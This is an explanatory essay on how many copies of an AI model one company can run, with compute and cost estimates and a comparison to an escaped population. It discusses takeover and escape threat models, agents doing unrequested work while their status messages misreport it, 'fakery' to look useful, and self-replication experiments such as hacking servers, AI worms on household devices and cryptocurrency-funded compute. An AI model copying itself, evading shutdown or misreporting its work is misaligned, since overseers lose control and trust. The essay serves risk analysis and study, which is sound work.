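# Large Populations of AI Copies Running Inside One Company

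## What it means to run a population of AI copies inside one company

An AI developer can run many copies of the same model at once on computers it owns or rents. The copies can write software, run experiments and pass work to one another, and developers increasingly use them for AI research itself. A population is all the copies running at the same time under one developer. It can exist without any copy having escaped, because the developer starts it on purpose, pays for its electricity and can, at least in principle, switch it off.

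Suppose a developer starts 100,000 copies of one model on its own servers one morning and assigns them AI research. One copy investigates why a training run keeps crashing. Another tests whether a change in the training data improves a small model. A few hundred review the results of last week's experiments, and many thousands write and check code. By evening some copies have finished and stopped, and a scheduling program has started new ones in their place. Staff set the goals and read a small part of the output, since nobody could read all of it.

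The figure of 100,000 is only an illustration, but AI agents already do this kind of work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes agents that run code themselves and hand hours of work to other agents. In May 2026, the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to its codebase, and human review of that code had become a bottleneck. Anthropic also sketches a possible future in which AI systems run an expanding "virtual lab" and people mostly oversee and verify.

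### Weights, copies and agents

Training a model produces a file of learned numbers called weights. Anyone with that file and enough suitable chips can run the model. Running it to produce output is called inference, which does not change the weights. The model reads and writes text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word.

A copy, or instance, is one running session of the model with its own task and its own working memory. All copies share the same weights, so they have the same abilities and flaws and differ only in the text each is processing. Running another copy does not require duplicating the weights, because chips that hold one set can serve many sessions at once.

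An agent is a copy that acts through tools over many steps. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple way to build one. A controlling program sends the model a prompt that contains a goal and a list of possible actions. The model writes out its reasoning and then names an action, such as a command to run on a computer. The program carries out the action, adds it and its result to the prompt, and sends the longer prompt back to the model for the next step. Some of the agents in the paper could also delegate a task to a subagent. The subagent had the same weights but started with a fresh context, so its only record of the earlier work was what the messages between the two contained.

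That is why a company pays only for computing time when it adds another copy. To add a human researcher, it has to find one, pay a salary and wait while the newcomer learns the job. With a copy, the training is already paid for, and a written summary can introduce the project. As a rough guide to the price, Anthropic reports that its agents worked in parallel on an open problem in AI safety for a total of 800 hours and used about $18,000 of computing, or some $22 per agent-hour. The supply of chips still limits how many copies can run, and inference competes for those chips with the training of new models.

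*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defined internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that develops it. A wider definition also includes a developer's own use of models that it sells to the public. This fits a population of copies better, because a copy doing research on company servers is in the same position whether or not customers can buy access to the same model. Stix and colleagues, most of them at the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, expected the most advanced systems to be used inside their developers' companies first, and some never to be released. They reasoned that AI researchers are the scarcest and most valuable labour these companies have, so a system that can do their work may be worth more inside the company than on the market.

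Internal copies may also work under looser rules than public ones. Apollo Research's summary of *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes internal systems that might have wider permissions to change code, run commands and access company infrastructure, possibly before anyone has finished assessing them. The users of an internal system can also be AI systems. Stix and colleagues acknowledged that little public information existed about how companies arranged this, so their account describes what could happen more than what anyone had observed.

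### Four events that can happen separately

People who worry about AI systems getting out of control often think of four different events together: more copies start running, the weights leave the company, agents run without permission, and humans can no longer correct or stop the system. Any one of these can happen without the other three.

The simplest case is growth in numbers. The developer in the example goes from running 100,000 copies to 200,000. The weights stay on the same servers, staff have approved every copy's task, and an engineer can cancel the whole job. The company now has twice as much output to check, which may be a problem, but it still has its model and authority over it.

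The weights can leave the company without any copy doing anything. If a thief copied the file to a portable drive, the number of running copies would not change, no agent would have acted without permission, and the company would control its own population exactly as before. But it would have no sure way of getting the file back. The same is true when a developer publishes its weights on purpose, as Meta did with Llama 4 and the Chinese company DeepSeek did with R1. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), nobody can fully recall weights once the public can download them. As of December 2025, no theft of model weights had been publicly confirmed, so weights ordinarily left through deliberate release.

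Agents can run without permission even on the machines where they are supposed to be. Twenty of the 100,000 agents might, for example, finish their task early and carry on with work that nobody requested, while their status messages still describe the old task. The population has not grown and the weights have not moved. If an engineer notices, the sessions end within seconds. METR, where Kinniment and most of her colleagues worked, uses the term "rogue deployment" for a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), to which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI contributed, concluded that internal agents of that period plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust against security and monitoring. METR therefore judged that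 agents might go unnoticed for a time, but that a company that looked hard enough could still shut them down. It expected companies' ability to do so to weaken substantially within months.

Humans can lose control even when every agent acts with permission. For example, a company might spend two years putting its 100,000 copies in charge of its research, security checks and accounts, while the employees who understood those systems leave. If the managers then come to dislike the direction of the research, they could find that they cannot change it without bringing the company to a halt. This could happen even if no copy was added, no file moved and no agent broke a rule. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the society-wide form of this "passive loss of control", in which people rely so heavily on AI for decisions that they no longer steer. The report focuses mainly on the active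 form, in which AI systems themselves undermine oversight. In the severe scenarios it covers, regaining control is either impossible or "extremely costly". That phrase is open to interpretation, so it is unclear whether managers who could shut down the copies only by bankrupting the company would count as having lost control.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists a system's ability to create or maintain copies of itself as only one of seven capabilities relevant to loss of control. The others include deception, persuasion and the evasion of oversight. For loss of control to occur, a system would need several of these capabilities in combination, a tendency to use them harmfully, and a setting that gave it the access to do so. Internal deployment mainly affects the setting, because a developer that wants its systems to do research has to give them access to code and computers.

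The four events can lead to one another. Someone who steals the weights can start copies elsewhere, and agents running without permission could start more like themselves on company machines. But the events require different protections, because securing the weights against theft doesn't limit a population that the company itself keeps enlarging, and capping the number of copies doesn't prevent theft.

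### Where the idea came from

Holden Karnofsky, a grantmaker who later joined Anthropic, argued in a 2022 post on the blog Cold Takes, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, that AI systems with roughly human abilities could defeat humanity if there were very many of them and they worked together. Earlier writers, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom, had mostly imagined the danger coming from a machine far more intelligent than any person, able to invent new weapons or manipulate people at will.

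His estimate of how many rests on the gap between the cost of developing a model and the cost of running it, which he compared to the gap between what Microsoft spent on Windows and what it costs one person to use it. Drawing on a forecasting report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he assumed that the first human-level system would arrive around 2036. Training it would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, and running one copy would take about 10¹⁴ operations a second. If the developer then turned the computing power used for training over to running copies, it would get

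10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds of running time, or about 300 million years.

The developer could use this to run about 300 million copies for one year each. That is more than 1,000 times the workforce of Google or Intel, and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky assumed that each copy would be as capable as a skilled person working remotely, but no faster. He expected the number of copies to grow, because they could earn money to rent more hardware and find ways to run more copies on the hardware they had.

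Karnofsky accepted that people's ability to unplug the servers would make things harder for the AI systems, but thought a large population would probably find some way round it. It might recruit human allies to rent property and servers elsewhere. Or it might stay on the company's own machines and use what he called "fakery" to make it look as if it were doing useful work. This is the least secure part of the case, because he offered the scenarios as speculative illustrations and did not examine the monitoring that would determine how easily a population could hide. He also assumed, for the sake of argument, that the AI systems would coordinate to overthrow humanity, which cannot be inferred from the size of the population.

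Early evaluation work was concerned with AI copies spreading outside the company that developed them. Kinniment and colleagues wanted to measure "autonomous replication and adaptation", meaning a system's ability to make money, use it to obtain computing power, install its own weights on new machines, and change its approach when a plan failed. They worried about a system able to "proliferate large numbers of copies outside of human control". They wrote of years of running time and thousands or millions of copies. They gave no figure for speed, but noted that the copies could spend money on making themselves faster. They deliberately left escape from the developer out of the test so that the measurement would still be useful if somebody leaked or stole the weights.

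"Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks" describes tests of four agents built from versions of GPT-4 and Claude. The 12 tasks ranged from finding a password in a file system to carrying out a phishing attack, and all were meant to be easier than real replication. The agents completed only the easiest. This result offers little reassurance about a population of copies inside a company. The developer buys the chips and installs the weights itself, so a model that failed all 12 tasks could still be running as 100,000 copies the next day. Testing whether a model can acquire its own money and computing power helps us assess the danger outside the company, but we learn very little from it about what many copies could do when the company provides those resources.

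In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay of October 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of copies of a model more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. The copies could work separately or together. Like Karnofsky, Amodei estimated their number by assuming that the resources used to train the model would then be used to run copies, but he tied the estimate to the size of the computing clusters he expected by about 2027. Unlike Karnofsky, he assumed that each copy would work much faster than a human, at 10 to 100 times the speed. He based this on the systems of the time, which could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps 20. Writing a 500-word page in 20 seconds is about 33 tokens a second.

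The two estimates can represent similar volumes of work. A million copies at 10 to 100 times human speed get through as many steps as 10 to 100 million people, so "millions" of fast copies can match Karnofsky's hundreds of millions of slow ones. But a fast copy can also finish a long chain of dependent steps early, which no number of slow ones can do. Amodei warned against reading either figure as a measure of results. He pointed out that an air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots, and that a country of geniuses would likewise have to wait for experiments, data and the people it dealt with.

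The 2024 essay focused on benefits such as cured diseases and faster growth. In January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei asked what a national security adviser should make of the same country. He imagined 50 million geniuses who could take ten cognitive actions for every one that humans took. He thought such a population would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to, but he considered it an open question whether it would. He rejected the claim that training inevitably produces a drive for power, but he thought AI behaviour was unpredictable enough for the risk to be real.

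## How many copies one company can run, and how fast

Karnofsky and Amodei both estimated populations for computers that did not yet exist. For the chips a company already has, four quantities decide the number:

copies = (chips × share used for the task × tokens per second per chip) ÷ tokens per second per copy

The part in brackets is the total rate at which the chosen chips can write text. Dividing it by one copy's writing rate gives the number of copies that can write at the same time.

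### Counting from the chips

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, counts chips in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100. According to its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), Anthropic could use about 1.19 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 842,000 to 1.72 million, and OpenAI could use about 1.74 million. The OpenAI figure is more certain because it is based on electrical capacity that OpenAI disclosed. The Anthropic figure is based on an estimate of Anthropic's capacity in an OpenAI memo to investors, though it is reasonably consistent with the size of one large Amazon campus in Indiana.

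How many tokens a chip can generate per second depends on the model and on the length of the context, the text a copy is working from. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates this speed for Nvidia's Blackwell chips running Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Kimi K2.6 has a trillion parameters (the learned numbers in its weights) and uses 32 billion of them for each token. The 3.4 million Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could together generate 20 billion tokens a second if each request had 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. The total would fall to 6 billion with 25,000 tokens of input, roughly the average for a coding agent, and to 500 million with 128,000. Each Blackwell chip is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, so the three totals are roughly 2,350, 700 and 60 tokens a second per H100-equivalent.

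Suppose Anthropic gave 5% of its end-2025 chips to AI researchers with 25,000-token contexts, each writing 35 tokens a second. That is close to the speed at which companies were serving leading models to customers in May 2026. Then

1,190,000 × 0.05 × 700 ÷ 35 = 1,190,000 copies.

The number of copies equals the number of chips only by coincidence, because one H100-equivalent can serve 20 such copies and 5% of 20 is one. The table changes one input at a time.

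| Input changed | Copies |
|---|---|
| None | 1.2 million |
| Chips at the low or high end of the 90% range | 840,000 or 1.7 million |
| 1% of the chips | 240,000 |
| 20% of the chips | 4.8 million |
| 8,000 tokens of input | 4 million |
| 128,000 tokens of input | 100,000 |
| 70 tokens a second per copy | 600,000 |
| A model that costs four times as much to run | 300,000 |

The last row matters because Kimi K2.6 is probably smaller than the models that Anthropic and OpenAI use themselves. Epoch AI noted that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 sold for 7.5 times as much per token as Kimi K2.6, and guessed that about half of GPT-5.5's price was profit while Moonshot priced Kimi close to cost. On those guesses, GPT-5.5 costs nearly four times as much to run. The effects of the changes also multiply, so the same 5% of chips could run only about 25,000 copies of a model that size with 128,000-token contexts.

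Context length therefore affects the estimate more than uncertainty about the company's chip count does, and it is the factor outsiders know least about. The estimate for each chip is also on the high side. It is based on Nvidia's newest hardware, which supports four-bit arithmetic. The older H100 does not, and Amazon's Trainium2 chips accounted for about half of the power used by Anthropic's fleet. On the other hand, Epoch AI assumed that each request starts from scratch. An agent usually returns to a context that the machine has already processed and saved, so long contexts may require less computation than the table suggests.

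The supply of chips is also growing quickly. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent an entire data centre from SpaceX, with about 280,000 H100-equivalents. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, put the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If the number of chips also grew fourfold in a year, and nothing else changed, the 1.2 million copies would become nearly 5 million.

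### Counting from the training run

An older rule can be used to estimate how many copies a company can run without any information about its chips. Training a model takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token of training text. Two of them, a multiplication and an addition, process the token, and about four more calculate how to adjust the parameter. Generating a token takes only the first two. Let P be the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, T the length of the training run in seconds, and s the number of tokens per second that each copy writes.

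Operations needed for training: 6 × P × D

Operations per second that the hardware must deliver: 6PD ÷ T

Tokens per second that the same hardware can generate: (6PD ÷ T) ÷ 2P = 3D ÷ T

Copies: 3D ÷ (T × s)

With 15 trillion training tokens, a run of 10 million seconds (about 116 days) and 10 tokens a second per copy, this gives

3 × 15,000,000,000,000 ÷ (10,000,000 × 10) = 450,000 copies.

The number of copies a company can run on its training hardware doesn't depend on the model's size. A model with ten times as many parameters takes ten times as much computing power to run, but training it in the same time on the same amount of text would also have taken ten times as much hardware. Training on more text or finishing the run sooner raises the number, because either requires more chips. Karnofsky reached his figure of 300 million copies by the same kind of reasoning, but he assumed a much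 larger training run.

Ten tokens a second is slightly faster than a person thinks, if people think at about 380 words a minute. At 35 tokens a second, the same hardware runs about 129,000 copies.

The rule leaves out reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. Developers now do this after the first stage of training. Fitting it into the same 116 days would require more hardware, which would leave room for more copies afterwards. The rule also counts only the machines used for one training run, and a large developer has others for serving customers and testing ideas.

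### Why fewer copies fit in practice

Chips do much less useful arithmetic when they generate text than when they train, but the figure of 450,000 assumes they do the same amount. During training, a chip fetches a weight from memory and applies it to thousands of tokens at once, because all the text already exists. When a copy writes, it must finish one token before it can begin the next. The chips have to fetch the weights again at every step, which for Kimi K2.6 means moving about 500 gigabytes, so they spend much of their time waiting for data.

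Operators partly avoid this by batching, in which the chips fetch the weights once and use them to generate one token for each of hundreds of copies. But each copy also has its own KV cache, a store of intermediate results for the text in its context, which the chips must read at every step. Copies working on different text cannot share this cache. For Kimi K2.6, it takes up about 280 megabytes at 8,000 tokens and, at the same rate, would take up about 4.5 gigabytes at 128,000.

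A rack of 72 Blackwell chips has 13.4 terabytes of fast memory, enough to hold the weights and nearly 2,900 of these larger caches. But based on Epoch AI's totals, the rack could run only about 300 such copies at 35 tokens a second each, because the time needed to process and move so much context limits the number of copies more than memory does.

Epoch AI fitted its calculation to 111 benchmark runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same design, to see how far real machines fall short of their specifications. The chips reached about 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory speed, though the memory figure probably also reflects time spent moving data between chips. In *Compute Forecast*, Romeo Dean (2025) assumed that a developer would get 30 to 40% of its chips' rated arithmetic speed in training, but only 10% when serving the public, because requests arrive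 at irregular times and are hard to batch. That gap would reduce the 450,000 copies to between 110,000 and 150,000.

Chips that are under repair or waiting for work produce nothing, but Epoch AI counts all the chips available to a company, whether or not they are busy. An agent that waits an hour for a test to finish writes no tokens in that time, so the chips can serve another agent, provided there is somewhere to keep the first one's saved context. A company can therefore have many more agents open than the formula allows to write at once, without getting any more work out of its chips.

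### Trading numbers for speed

The same chips can run many slow copies or fewer fast ones. Over a wide range the exchange is one for one, as a simplified version of Epoch AI's calculation shows for a single rack with 8,000-token contexts, before any correction for real-world losses:

| Copies on the rack | Tokens per second for each copy | Tokens per second in total |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 67 | 667,000 |
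| 870 | 770 | 667,000 |
| 100 | 1,090 | 109,000 |

Cutting the number of copies from 10,000 to 870 doesn't reduce total output, because the chips' arithmetic speed is the limit in both cases. Cutting it further to 100 makes each copy only about 40% faster and reduces the rack's output to a sixth, because the chips still have to fetch the full weights for every step, however few copies share them. With 25,000-token contexts, the turning point comes at about 130 copies instead of 870.

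A single copy's speed is limited because each token depends on the one before. In Epoch AI's fitted version, each step has a fixed delay of about 5 milliseconds for communication and scheduling, and fetching the weights takes about 3 more, which allows about 125 steps a second. Speculative decoding can produce more than one token per step by having a small, fast model guess several tokens ahead and the large model check them together. Epoch AI estimated that this makes generation about three times as fast when memory speed is the limit. A copy of Kimi K2.6 sharing a rack with very few other copies might then write nearly 400 tokens a second, about 45 times the speed of human thought.

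Spreading the model over more chips means that each chip has less to fetch, but the chips spend more time exchanging results. Dean worked through an example with 1,000 imagined future chips built for inference and a model of 10 trillion parameters. With as many copies as memory allowed, the chips would run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second each. Arranged for speed, they would run 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second each. Each copy would be 30 times as fast, but with 440 times fewer copies, total output would fall by a factor of about 15.

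Chips with much faster memory would change these figures. Cerebras's WSE-3 can move data nearly 6,000 times as fast as an H100, but it holds only 44 gigabytes, so a model the size of Kimi K2.6 would need about a dozen of them just to store its weights.

Faster writing also speeds up only the part of a job spent writing. If an agent spends half its time waiting for programs to run, writing ten times as fast makes the whole job less than twice as fast. A company whose researchers mostly wait for experiments has little reason to run fewer copies so that each one writes faster.

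### Two estimates, and how they have held up

Dean's *Compute Forecast* is a supplement to *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario of very rapid AI progress. Its summary projects that by the end of 2027 the leading AI company will be able to run about 1 million copies of a superintelligent model at 50 times human thinking speed, using 6% of the company's computing power. Its detailed table projects 600,000 copies in the last quarter of 2027, each running at 430 tokens a second, which is also about 50 times human thinking speed.

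The projection assumes that the world will have 100 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027 and that the leading company will use 15 to 20% of them. It also assumes that the company will make its own inference chips, each with the arithmetic power of 100 H100s and the memory speed of 200, and that its best model will shrink from 10 trillion parameters to 2 trillion during 2027 while becoming far more capable, because AI researchers will keep finding more efficient methods. The share of computing power for running AI researchers stays at 6%, while experiments get 35%, because Dean thinks the company would by then have plenty of research labour but too little computing power for experiments.

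Dean's projections about chips have been close so far. Dean projected a world stock of 18 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that roughly 20 million had been sold by then, of which perhaps 16 million were installed and running. Dean expected the leading company to use an average of 1 million during 2025. OpenAI went from about 400,000 to 1.7 million over the year, averaging about 900,000 if it grew at a steady rate. Its computing power had been growing about fourfold a year, compared with the 3.4-fold Dean projected.

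The speeds look less certain. The table has copies running at 230 tokens a second in the first quarter of 2027. In May 2026, Epoch AI's spot checks found that customers were getting about 30 to 60 tokens a second from leading models. A company could run its internal copies faster than that on existing hardware, as the calculation for a single copy shows, but it would have to run fewer of them. Dean's forecast of both high speeds and large numbers depends on the new chips and, by the end of the year, the smaller model, neither of which can be checked until 2027.

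In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated how many people's work a company's AI systems could do, counting only the tasks those systems were able to do. Its estimate for OpenAI was about 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% range from 400,000 to around 300 million.

The calculation began with an estimate of OpenAI's daily token volume. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had 1.1 million H100-equivalents and used about 44% of them for inference. Given the computing power that GPT-5, then the company's main model, probably needed, that was enough for 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. A second estimate, based on the number of messages people sent to ChatGPT, was about 20 trillion. The combined estimate was 19 trillion.

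Epoch AI converted tokens into workers in two ways. The first assumes that a person thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours a day, which is about 240,000 tokens. At that rate, 19 trillion tokens a day match the thinking of 80 million people. But a model may need many more tokens than a person to do the same work, so the second method is based on how many tokens a model uses per task. On METR software tasks that take a human an hour, GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens. An eight-hour day of such work would take 800,000 to 8 million tokens, so the daily total would equal 2.4 to 24 million workers. The figure of 7 million combines the two methods.

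The chip count behind this estimate is also consistent with later data. Epoch AI's later figure of 1.74 million is for the end of 2025, a few months after the first, and a company whose computing power grows fourfold a year adds about 40% in three months. Most of the estimate's wide range comes from other factors, mainly the conversion rate between a model's tokens and a person's work, which differs from task to task and changes with every new model. The 7 million also covers all of OpenAI's inference, most of which was serving customers, so the company would have had to shut down ChatGPT to put all those workers on research.

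### Thirty thousand agents at Anthropic

These are estimates of what a company could run. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that about 30,000 agents were running at once on the company's main internal platform in August 2026.

That is far fewer than the 1.2 million in the worked example. By the same formula, 30,000 copies of a model like Kimi K2.6, running at 35 tokens a second with 25,000-token contexts, would need about 1,500 H100-equivalents, or 0.1% of what Anthropic had at the end of 2025. With 128,000-token contexts and a model that takes four times as much compute to run, they would need 70,000, or about 6%. The true share probably lies between the two, and would be smaller measured against the larger fleet Anthropic had by August. So Anthropic could very likely have run more agents than it did, if necessary by taking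 chips from customers or training. The count also leaves out any agents on other internal systems, so it is a minimum for the whole company.

Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) identified human attention as the bottleneck in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, so chips may not have limited the number of copies. Even employees in non-technical jobs would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. If that is right, the number of copies could grow quickly without new chips once people stopped trying to read it all.

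Anthropic's 30,000 agents, Dean's 600,000 copies and Epoch AI's 7 million workers do not all count the same thing, so the figures can't be compared directly. Anthropic's figure is for concurrent agents, meaning sessions open at the same moment. Each agent adds one to this count regardless of its speed, even while it is waiting for a program to finish.

Human-equivalent workers are a measure of output. An agent that wrote 35 tokens a second around the clock would produce about 3 million tokens a day. That would make it equivalent to 12 or 13 people by the thinking-speed method, but to between 0.4 and 4 by the method based on METR's tasks. Anthropic's 30,000 agents would then equal between 11,000 and 380,000 workers, or fewer if they spent much of their time waiting. Wilmers and colleagues found that by August 2026 interactive agents worked six times as many hours as employees, but an agent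 may produce more or less in an hour than a person does.

Neither count gives the number of separate minds, which depends on what a mind is taken to be. The 870 copies on one rack share a single set of weights, so they count as one mind if a mind is identified with the weights, and as 870 if it is identified with a running session. On the second view, the count also rises each time an agent hands a task to a fresh copy. The distinction matters in practice too. If 1,000 copies review a piece of code, a flaw that one of them was trained to overlook will probably get past them all, whereas 1,000 human reviewers would each bring their own education to the task.

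## What the company supplies that an escaped population would have to find

All these estimates assume that somebody has already bought the chips, connected them and paid for the electricity. An escaped population would have to arrange all of that itself, along with repairs, network links, a copy of the weights and some way to keep people from switching it off. A developer routinely provides nearly all of these because it wants the work done.

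### The outside case

In November 2024, METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* described how AI agents might survive outside any developer's control. According to summaries in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) and *The Closing Window* (2026), the agents would take the steps that Kinniment and colleagues had described, from earning money to installing their own weights, and would also adapt to attempts to shut them down. METR found no decisive barrier to such a population growing large, but this was a judgement about future systems, since the agents of 2024 could not yet complete every step.

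The following year, Black, Stickland and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute tested the steps separately. Their benchmark, RepliBench, has 86 tasks covering four needs: obtaining resources, getting the weights out, setting up copies on new machines, and staying on those machines for long periods. They concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication. The institute reported that models were consistently good at obtaining computing power but struggled to set up copies on it and keep their access.

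*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent could break into a deliberately vulnerable server, install a language model there and get it to answer a request. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, broke in on all 36 attempts but left a working model behind in only two of them. Opus 4.6, released nine months later, broke in on 35 of 36 attempts and left a working model behind in 29. The improvement came after the break-in, in getting a model installed and running. A small open-weight model, Qwen3.6-27B, also copied itself from one machine to three others, across three continents, in 2 hours and 41 minutes after a single instruction from a human.

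However, the Claude agents were installing Qwen's weights, because they had no access to their own. The researchers also told the agents which server to attack, and the servers lacked the defences that a real company would have. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle in practice would probably be finding servers that have both suitable chips and a usable weakness. Nobody tried to remove the copies, so the experiment gives little evidence of how long they could stay. Sourbut's *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (October 2026) still classed full escape as hypothetical, though AI agents had by then broken out of containment and into other people's systems.

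### Chips, power and repairs

Suppose 100,000 copies each write 70 tokens a second for a quarter of the time and spend the rest waiting. Together they average 1.75 million tokens a second. If the model takes four times as much compute to run as Kimi K2.6 and the contexts are 25,000 tokens long, producing those tokens requires about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents draw 1.9 gigawatts, or about 1.1 kilowatts each. At that rate, the population would draw about 11 megawatts, roughly as much as 9,000 American homes.

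Ten thousand H100-equivalents would be 0.6% of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips from cloud companies, whose technicians install them and replace the ones that fail. Even CoreWeave, a specialist cloud company, needed about three months in early 2025 to start earning money from chips after delivery, though it had cut that to weeks by the end of the year.

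Epoch AI estimates that the five largest developers used less than half of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, which leaves at least 6 million H100-equivalents in other hands. The escaped population would need less than 0.2% of them. This supports METR's view on the number of chips, but their owners want to fill them with paying work, and demand was strong enough in 2026 to push rental prices up by about 30%.

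An escaped population could rent chips from a provider, which would supply power and repairs but could cancel the account. It could also hijack chips. *Import AI 467* (Clark, 2026) describes a prototype virus that breaks into computers and uses their chips to run the AI model that plans the next break-in. The owner of a hijacked machine unknowingly pays for its electricity and maintenance. But the owner may notice that the machine has slowed down, and a routine reinstallation would delete the copy.

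Hiding a leading model this way would be hard. According to *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026), some leading models are thought to have more than 5 trillion parameters. Even compressed to four bits per parameter, the weights would take up 2.5 terabytes. That would fill the memory of at least 32 H100s, and running the model would require more.

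Small models can run in more places than large ones. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, expect models of 30 billion parameters or fewer to be able to copy themselves across cheap household devices soon after the end of 2026. As Nolan reports, the researchers split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 Android TV boxes costing about $55 each, where it ran slowly. They also released an AI worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, on a simulated network of eight devices. With GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model, the worm reached all eight devices in four of five trials. Smaller models completed individual steps but couldn't carry out the full sequence.

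Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of Rocky Linux, objected that the researchers' own software launched the AI programs, that the researchers told the programs to spread, and that the target machines required no login. These are good reasons to doubt that such a worm would do as well on real devices. They matter less for the TV boxes, which were used to test whether the hardware could run the model.

Zhou and Freeman expect the number of infected devices to double over a period of days. If it doubled every three days, a worm that started on one device would take about two months to reach 1.5 million, enough to run 100,000 copies on 15 devices each. Those copies would be slow and much less capable than the ones a developer runs.

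### Links, weights and training code

The chips in a company's rack exchange the results needed for each token within a few milliseconds. If an escaped population split one model across 15 machines in different places, and each handover took 20 milliseconds, a token would take 300 milliseconds and the copy would write about three tokens a second. The company's copies also share storage and can message one another freely. Outside the company, any message between two copies might lead investigators from one to the other.

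An escaped population would also reproduce more slowly, because it would have to copy the weights to each new machine. In the experiments by Air and colleagues, copying and installing a model of about 119 gigabytes took 30 to 60 minutes. At the same pace, 2.5 terabytes would take 10 to 21 hours, and over a home connection that uploads 20 megabits a second, it would take nearly 12 days. Inside the company, a new copy can start on chips that already hold the weights.

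Getting the weights is the easy part for an agent running on an open-weight model. Some agents in the experiments downloaded them from a public website without anyone suggesting it. An agent running on closed weights would have to steal them from a developer that guards them. Anthropic's risk report, for instance, has a separate appendix on weight security. The agent could install a weaker open model instead, as the Claude agents did, but the copies that spread would then have only that model's abilities.

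Training code matters more the longer the population lasts. A developer keeps training new versions, so its population can become more capable from month to month without any copy having to arrange it. An escaped population without the code, the data and a large cluster would be stuck with roughly the abilities it left with, plus whatever it could learn by other means, such as notes left for later copies. Nolan reports that when small models in Anthropic's study left such notes, success at setting up a model rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones.

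*The AI Risk Spectrum* also predicts that copies better at hiding or earning money would replace the others, as in natural selection. But because the copies share the same weights, selection could act only on differences in their notes, instructions and supporting software until the population could afford to retrain itself.

### The yearly bill

The same 100,000 copies give a simple estimate of the cost. There are about 31.5 million seconds in a year, so each copy writes

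70 × ¼ × 31,500,000 ≈ 550 million tokens a year.

At $15 per million tokens, Anthropic's 2024 price for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that comes to about $8,300 per copy, or $0.8 billion for all 100,000. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a price of $40 per million output tokens. At that price, the bill is about $22,000 per copy, or $2.2 billion in total, though for a far more capable model. A faster mode costs twice as much per token.

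This leaves out what the copies read, for which Anthropic charges $8 per million tokens. An agent with 25,000-token contexts and 1,000-token replies reads 25 tokens for every one it writes. If each copy did the same, reading would add $11 billion at full price. In practice it would add much less, because an agent mostly rereads text that the machine has already processed, and providers usually discount that text heavily.

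A developer, however, pays for the chips rather than its own list price. Air and colleagues put the rent for a pair of H100s at $5 to $8 an hour, so 10,000 H100-equivalents would cost about $220 million to $350 million a year. With 128,000-token contexts, the same copies would need nearly 120,000 H100-equivalents and cost $2.6 billion to $4.1 billion a year. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, so the population would take 0.4% to 8% of that budget. Investors and customers pay for this, and the company also gives up what it could have earned by selling that chip time.

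An escaped population would have to earn the money to pay for its chips. The lower estimate is only $6 to $10 per copy per day, which an agent able to do skilled work could probably make. But that assumes hundreds of copies sharing each set of chips efficiently. A lone copy of a 5-trillion-parameter model would need all 32 H100s to itself, at a rent of $0.7 million to $1.1 million a year. To keep the cost per copy low, the population would need to run on large clusters, which are easier to detect.

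An escaped population would also have trouble paying for computing. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes an agent that collects its income in a cryptocurrency wallet, pays for its own computing and storage, keeps a reserve for months when income is low, and rents another machine for a new copy once it has saved enough. Because the agent has no legal identity, it would struggle to open a bank account and would depend on suppliers that accept cryptocurrency. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) reports a test of a similar cycle, in which software agents rent ordinary servers and pay in Bitcoin. The test used a replica of the Bitcoin network and the server market, so no real supplier could refuse the agents. The agents also needed only servers that deliver files, which are much cheaper than servers that can run a large model.

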